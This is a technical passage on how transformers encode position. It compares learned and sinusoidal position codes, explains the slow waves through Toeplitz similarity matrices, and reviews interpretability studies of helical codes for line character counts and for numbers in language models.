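The difference in size explains little of this, because two of 48 equally important directions would hold only 4%. The separate term for gaps is a more likely reason, because it can handle the order of nearby words and so allow the table to record where a token is in the document as a whole. Lequeu and colleagues found that the model uses these coordinates to separate sentences and paragraphs. The baseline has only its table, so it needs fast waves to distinguish neighbouring tokens. But the experiment changed both the separation and the gap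 term, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Learned codes are smoother than the sinusoidal one

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, extended the comparison to models without a position table. They averaged the vectors at each position over 6,400 texts, so that differences between the texts mostly cancelled, then subtracted the overall mean to get what they call the positional basis. The table gives averages over each model's layers, on web text.

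| Model | How position enters | Estimated number of directions | Size relative to the full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned table | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned table | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | penalty on distance in the scores | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 |

BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors to their input, but their layers still produce a position component. It spans about as few directions as GPT-2's but makes up a smaller part of the whole vector.

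The learned codes concentrate more of their variance in a few directions, and more of their energy in slow waves, than the sinusoidal code does. The similarity between two positions also changes more smoothly with distance in the learned codes. In the sinusoidal code, similarity drops quickly at first, which produces a sharp ridge along the diagonal in a plot of all pairs of positions. GPT-2's plot doesn't have this ridge.

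To measure this, Song and Zhong split the grid of similarities into waves. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95.4% of the energy, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. The fastest of those ten waves takes about 114 tokens per cycle. In the original transformer, 81 of the 256 circles turn faster than that. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat because the calculation squares each wave's contribution to the similarities, which shrinks small contributions relative to large ones. The fast waves in GPT-2's table are weak, but they may still help the model tell neighbouring positions apart.

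Song and Zhong also prove that smooth similarities need only a few slow waves. With the k slowest waves, one can reproduce the grid to within

6D_m / (8k)^m

where D_m measures the sharpest change in the grid's m-th differences. If D_m is moderate, doubling k divides this limit by 2^m. The theorem connects the low number of directions with the slow waves, but it starts from smoothness and doesn't explain where that comes from.

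Smoothness may help attention. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the score computed from the position parts alone is highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. If scores change smoothly, nearby tokens also score highly, and the head attends locally. The position vectors are also nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the text's content, which can keep the two terms that mix position and content small, although adding the two kinds of vector doesn't force them to be perpendicular.

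### Why slow waves appear

Suppose training pushes the similarity of positions p and q towards a value C(p − q) that depends only on the gap between them. A grid of these values, with one row and one column per position, repeats a single number along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) explains that the covariance matrix of any signal whose statistics stay the same along its length also has this form.

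PCA looks for the patterns that such a matrix only rescales, its eigenvectors. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the amount of variance in that direction. If the positions form a closed loop, these patterns are exact waves. Multiplying the matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

Σ_q C(p − q) e^(ikq) = e^(ikp) Σ_g C(g) e^(−ikg)

where g is the gap. The right-hand side is the same wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on p. As a function of k, this number is the spectrum of C. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency get the same number λ, so together they make a circle, and with N positions its radius is √(2λ/N).

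If four positions form a loop, and each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.25 with the opposite position, the similarity matrix multiplies the waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) by 0.75. The four positions therefore lie on a circle of radius 0.61 in the plane of these two waves. The matrix multiplies the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) by only 0.25. Slow waves have more variance because neighbours are more alike than distant positions.

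A text has two ends, so its first and last tokens aren't neighbours. If we cut the loop, the first and fourth positions are three steps apart, and we can give them a similarity of 0.125. The sine and cosine that formed the circle then become vectors with different eigenvalues. One becomes (2, 1, −1, −2), which falls from one end to the other like half a wave, and its eigenvalue rises to 1. The other becomes roughly (1, −0.78, −0.78, 1), a full wave with an eigenvalue of 0.54.

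Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both cases for word embeddings, which depend on how often words occur near each other. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and months form a loop, so the theory predicts that their embeddings lie on circles. A range of historical years has two ends, so the theory predicts an open curve made of waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. Both predictions match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

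In both cases the similarity falls roughly as e^(−g/σ) with the gap g, where σ is the distance over which it fades. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the wave with frequency k_n has amplitude

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

When σ = 1, which is half the range, the four slowest waves complete 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles and account for about 45%, 20%, 9% and 6% of the variance. As σ grows, the cycle counts approach 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

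This may account for the axis of GPT-2's helix. A half-wave moves steadily in one direction from the first position to the last, so over 1,024 tokens it looks much like the drift of a true helix along its axis. The exponential formula doesn't fit exactly, because however large σ is, the formula puts at most about 83% of the variance in three directions, compared with 90% in GPT-2's table.

The formula also explains why learned codes contain more slow waves than the designed ladder. The ladder has the same number of circles, all of the same radius, in every doubling of frequency. In a learned code with exponential similarity, each doubling has half the total variance of the one before, once the waves are much shorter than σ.

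*Symmetry in language statistics* proves these results for word embeddings. A position table is trained only through its effect on attention, so the theory applies to GPT-2's table only by analogy. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), which also deals with words, extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of a sphere, and uses the sphere's symmetries to explain how language models represent the positions of stars.

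Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

### Does the explanation fit position tables?

The explanation requires attention to depend mainly on the gap between tokens. Wang, Shang and colleagues tested this in *On Position Embeddings in BERT* (2021) by giving BERT texts of one repeated word, so that only position could affect attention in the first layer. They calculated an index that is 0 if attention depends only on the gap.

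| Position code | All tokens | Without the special start and end markers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.994 |
| Learned table | 0.503 | 0.014 |
| Sinusoidal, fixed frequencies | 0.255 | 0.214 |
| Sinusoidal, trainable frequencies | 0.065 | 0.038 |

Apart from the markers, the learned table comes closest to depending only on gaps, although its design doesn't require this. The start marker is always at position 0, so treating that position differently can be useful, and a learned table allows it. The fixed sinusoidal code does worse than the learned table because the query and key matrices mix its circles. However, the comparison favours the learned table because all the models started from a BERT already trained with one, and the other codes had to replace it during seven further passes through the data.

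Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on additions of numbers with five to ten digits. A digit's role depends on where the plus and equals signs are as well as on its distance from other digits, so there is less reason to expect smooth waves. The ten lowest frequencies held only about half of the energy, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The real difference is even larger, because ten frequencies are almost a third of those available when the longest addition has 33 characters.

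The addition model was over 99% accurate on lengths it had seen but scored only 8% to 33% on numbers with one to four digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness causes this failure. A version with RoPE also lacked smoothness and scored 13% to 39%, so replacing the table with designed circles didn't solve the problem.

### Letting training move the frequencies

A compromise between the two designs keeps the circles but makes their frequencies trainable. *Encoding Word Order in Complex Embeddings* gives every word its own frequencies. Wang, Shang and colleagues instead used one list of frequencies for all words in BERT, starting from the values in the original ladder. Their position code has 384 trainable numbers, compared with about 393,000 in BERT's position table.

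The frequencies stayed fairly close to the ladder, but most ended up lower. Even these modest changes affected the code considerably, and distant positions became more similar than in the original. Similarity also fell steadily over a longer range in models fine-tuned to find answers in a passage than in those fine-tuned to classify texts.

The table gives average scores on the GLUE language tests and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The second version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

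| Position code | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 36.47 | 50.48 |
| Learned table | 82.2 | 89.44 | 76.43 |
| Sinusoidal, fixed frequencies | 80.5 | 89.45 | 76.12 |
| Sinusoidal, trainable frequencies | 80.6 | 89.65 | 77.24 |

Training the frequencies helps slightly on SQuAD and makes almost no difference on GLUE. The learned table does best on GLUE, where the model bases its answer on the start marker. All three codes perform similarly on SQuAD 1.1, much as in the 2017 comparison.

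In Karypis and colleagues' RoPE models, too, training slowed the slowest circles but hardly changed the fast ones. At a gap of g tokens, the derivative of cos(gθ) with respect to the frequency θ is −g sin(gθ). For a slow circle, this has the same sign at every gap up to half a wavelength, so different pairs of tokens can push the frequency in the same direction. For a fast circle, the sign changes every few tokens and the pushes largely cancel. Fast frequencies may therefore stay where they start, whatever their values, so their stability in training doesn't prove that the fast part of the ladder is right. A better test would be to start from equally spaced frequencies and check whether training moves them towards a geometric ladder.

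### Designed and learned codes side by side

None of the learned position tables reproduced the designed ladder, though they did about as well as it on short texts. The last column below combines GPT-2's table with measurements of its averaged vectors over 512 positions.

| | Original sinusoidal code | RoPE in LLaMA 7B | Sinusoidal code with trainable frequencies, in BERT | GPT-2's learned table |
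|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of circles | 256 | 64 per head | 384 | Not fixed; about 15 directions at the input, enough for seven circles |
| Frequencies | Geometric ladder from 1 to about 1/10,000 | Almost the same range in larger steps | Start on the ladder, then mostly fall | Mostly waves with fewer than five cycles in 512 tokens |
| Radii | All equal | Depend on the content of each key | All equal | Larger for slow waves |
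| Beyond the trained range | Every position has a vector, but slow circles reach new angles | Every position has a rotation, but the model fails unless an engineer stretches the circles | Every position has a vector, but slow circles reach new angles | No vector exists |

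## Codes that networks form for character counts and numbers

A language model has to represent some quantities that its position code doesn't supply. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, it needs a count of the characters already on the current line, but its input is a list of tokens of different lengths. In arithmetic, it needs the size of a number. Networks learn codes for both quantities in training, and both look like helices.

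### The count of characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. They removed the line breaks from prose texts and inserted new ones at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

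The researchers came across signs of a curve while tracing which features led the model to predict a line break. They were using a dictionary of 10 million features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that tend to respond to one kind of input. One feature was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. With further searching they found ten in all, with overlapping ranges. At most character counts two features were active, and the balance shifted smoothly from one to the next, as it would if the features marked points along a continuous curve.

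To see the curve, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The first six principal components capture 95% of the variance. In the first three, the curve resembles a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way.

A linear formula also predicts the count from these vectors, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Such a formula can work even if the counts lie on a curve, because a weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, as Karkada and colleagues show. If the counts did lie on a straight line, keeping 150 of them well separated would require some very long vectors, which is also the problem with a plain counter.

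### Why few dimensions produce ripples

Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. That is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in six. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as the result of squeezing this ideal code into fewer dimensions.

Suppose the 150 counts form a loop. The similarity matrix then splits into waves, and the best code in five dimensions keeps the five strongest: a constant, a circle that turns once around the loop, and a circle that turns twice. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, these waves have almost equal weight, and the similarity of two vectors an angle x apart on the loop is

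(1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x) / 5

This is 1 at a gap of zero, drops to 0 at 30 counts and −0.25 at 44, then rises to 0.2 at 75, on the far side of the loop. This rebound is the ringing that Li and colleagues warned would occur if a series of frequencies stops abruptly.

The ripples in the curve come from the second, faster circle. It helps separate neighbouring counts, which end up 41% farther apart than they would on a single circle with vectors of the same length. However, it also makes some distant counts slightly similar again.

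Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without assuming any waves, by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop with the same ringing. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball.

Circles describe Haiku's curve well but not perfectly. A given number of Fourier waves explains at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of PCA directions, which are the best possible. One reason for the gap is that features for higher counts cover wider ranges. The model therefore seems to separate 120 from 121 less clearly than 20 from 21, whereas a true screw line would space both pairs equally.

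### Rotating the curve to find the end of the line

The model also stores the width of earlier lines, on a similar curve, at the tokens that end those lines. Certain attention heads compare this width with the current line's character count. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. If the offset is 8, for example, a head attends most strongly to the last line break when the count is 42 in a 50-character line, or 92 in a 100-character line.

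Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their model would learn to shift positions with a linear map, and this network does so with a code it learned itself. Shifting positions this way is also a good reason for the code to consist of circles. A linear map can slide a curve built from circles along itself, but as Gurnee and colleagues point out, most rippled curves have no such map.

One head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because the first head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two other heads with different offsets distinguish these cases. The sum of the three heads' outputs lies on a curve with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

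Finally, the model has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one place that needs a line break and one that doesn't, such a boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents with 150-character lines. The table gives the layer where a linear formula predicted the count best.

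| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, the character counts lie in order along a smooth curve. This curve differs from Haiku's in two ways. The signal peaks in later layers, never in the first two, and three directions account for about as much of the variance as six do in Haiku. The second difference may come from the text, since T-Tech used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used 28 different widths.

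GPT-2 predicts line breaks poorly even though its table of token positions forms a clear helix, so a good code for token positions doesn't automatically provide one for character counts. The largest GPT-2 predicts far fewer line breaks than the much smaller Pythia 410M, so size doesn't explain the poor performance. T-Tech suspects differences in training data.

T-Tech fitted a steady rotation in the plane of the first two directions and got a period of about 155 characters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, close to the line width. This is weak evidence that the models fit a circle to the width, because PCA of any smooth curve over 150 counts tends to give waves with about one cycle over that range. The rotation also isn't steady. At Llama's average turn of 1.94 degrees per character, a full circle would take 186 characters rather than 155. Repeating the test with 80-character lines would show whether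 the period changes with the width, but not whether the model or the analysis causes the change.

Results for other quantities are mixed. Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3 4B (*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, 2026). They found simple curves only where the model can read the value from the token itself. That can't be a general rule, because a character count requires adding up many tokens. The rotation by attention heads also varied. For indentation, it was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen than in Gemma.

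### Numbers on four circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors. They added 100 because it was also strong and because we write numbers in base 10.

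The term a is the straight line that the screw-line theorem allows and bounded position codes leave out. From 0 to 99, the line doesn't grow enough to make the vectors very long, and GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100. All four circles return to their starting points after 100 steps, so the line is needed to distinguish 0 from 100. Its exact size is uncertain. The line and the slowest sine have a correlation of −0.78 between 0 and 99, so the fit can offset a change in one by changing the other.

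The circle with period 2 is really the single alternating coordinate that whole-number positions allow, since sin(πa) is always zero.

The terms in C are mostly perpendicular and roughly increase in size with the period, so the slower circles have larger radii. The table compares both learned codes with the original position code.

| | Original sinusoidal code | Character count in Haiku | Numbers in GPT-J |
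|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 256 circles | Six directions hold 95% of the variance | Three circles, one alternating coordinate and a line |
| Speeds | Geometric ladder | A few slow waves | Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Radii | Equal | Larger for the main slow waves | Roughly increase with the period |
| Straight line | No | Not needed in the Fourier fit | Yes |

The learned periods follow decimal notation. Four geometrically spaced periods from 2 to 100 would instead be 2, 7.4, 27 and 100. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition in different bases. In base 10, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were easy to read from the number vectors. In base 15, the same was true of remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

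The full code has more than four periods. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found that all eight share the same 63 strongest frequencies.

### Does the network use the circles?

A wave in a code can be useless to the network. Suppose we represent each number n by n itself, plus 1 if n is odd. The numbers 0 to 5 become 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6. This code contains a wave of period 2, but no threshold on its values separates odd numbers from even ones.

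Fu and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a linear classifier predicted the last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance, while with the transformer's vectors it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

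Gurnee and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model. When they deleted the six directions that hold the character count, Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line with 42 characters and, within those six directions only, replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Both tests show that the model uses these directions, but not that it needs circles within them, because the replacement vectors were measured averages rather than points on fitted circles.

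Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fitted form by running GPT-J on pairs of problems such as 27 + 15 and 61 + 15. In the second problem, they replaced the vector for 61 with the fitted vector for 27, then measured how much the score of the answer 42 rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer, as a percentage of the rise that the real vector produced.

| Task | Circles and line | Circles only | Nine PCA directions | Polynomial |
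|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |

For addition and subtraction, the fit using circles and a line does better than PCA with the same number of terms, though the line contributes little. The fit also worked for numbers it wasn't fitted to and failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers, so its success isn't just a result of having many adjustable terms. But it does worse than PCA on multiplication and division, which must depend on something else in the vectors.

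GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers on circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% are off by exactly ten. A change of ten keeps a number at the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 and moves it only on the circle with the longest period, by 36 degrees.

To add on a circle, a network has to add angles. For 27 + 15, the angle on the circle with period 10 goes from 7 tenths of a turn to 12 tenths, which is the same as 2 tenths and gives the last digit of 42. Adding the two vectors doesn't add their angles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that does. Adding along a line would be simpler but too imprecise. When they tried it with a line that fitted GPT-J's vectors with an R² of 0.997, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 were correct, compared with over 80% for the model.

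A network may form a genuine circle and still not use it in a calculation that seems to call for it. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, so it could find the month six months after August by going halfway round. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The circle of months for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition.

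The addition itself does use circles with decimal periods. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, which fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Rotating the circles by hand also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold. So other parts of the vectors probably carry some of the result.
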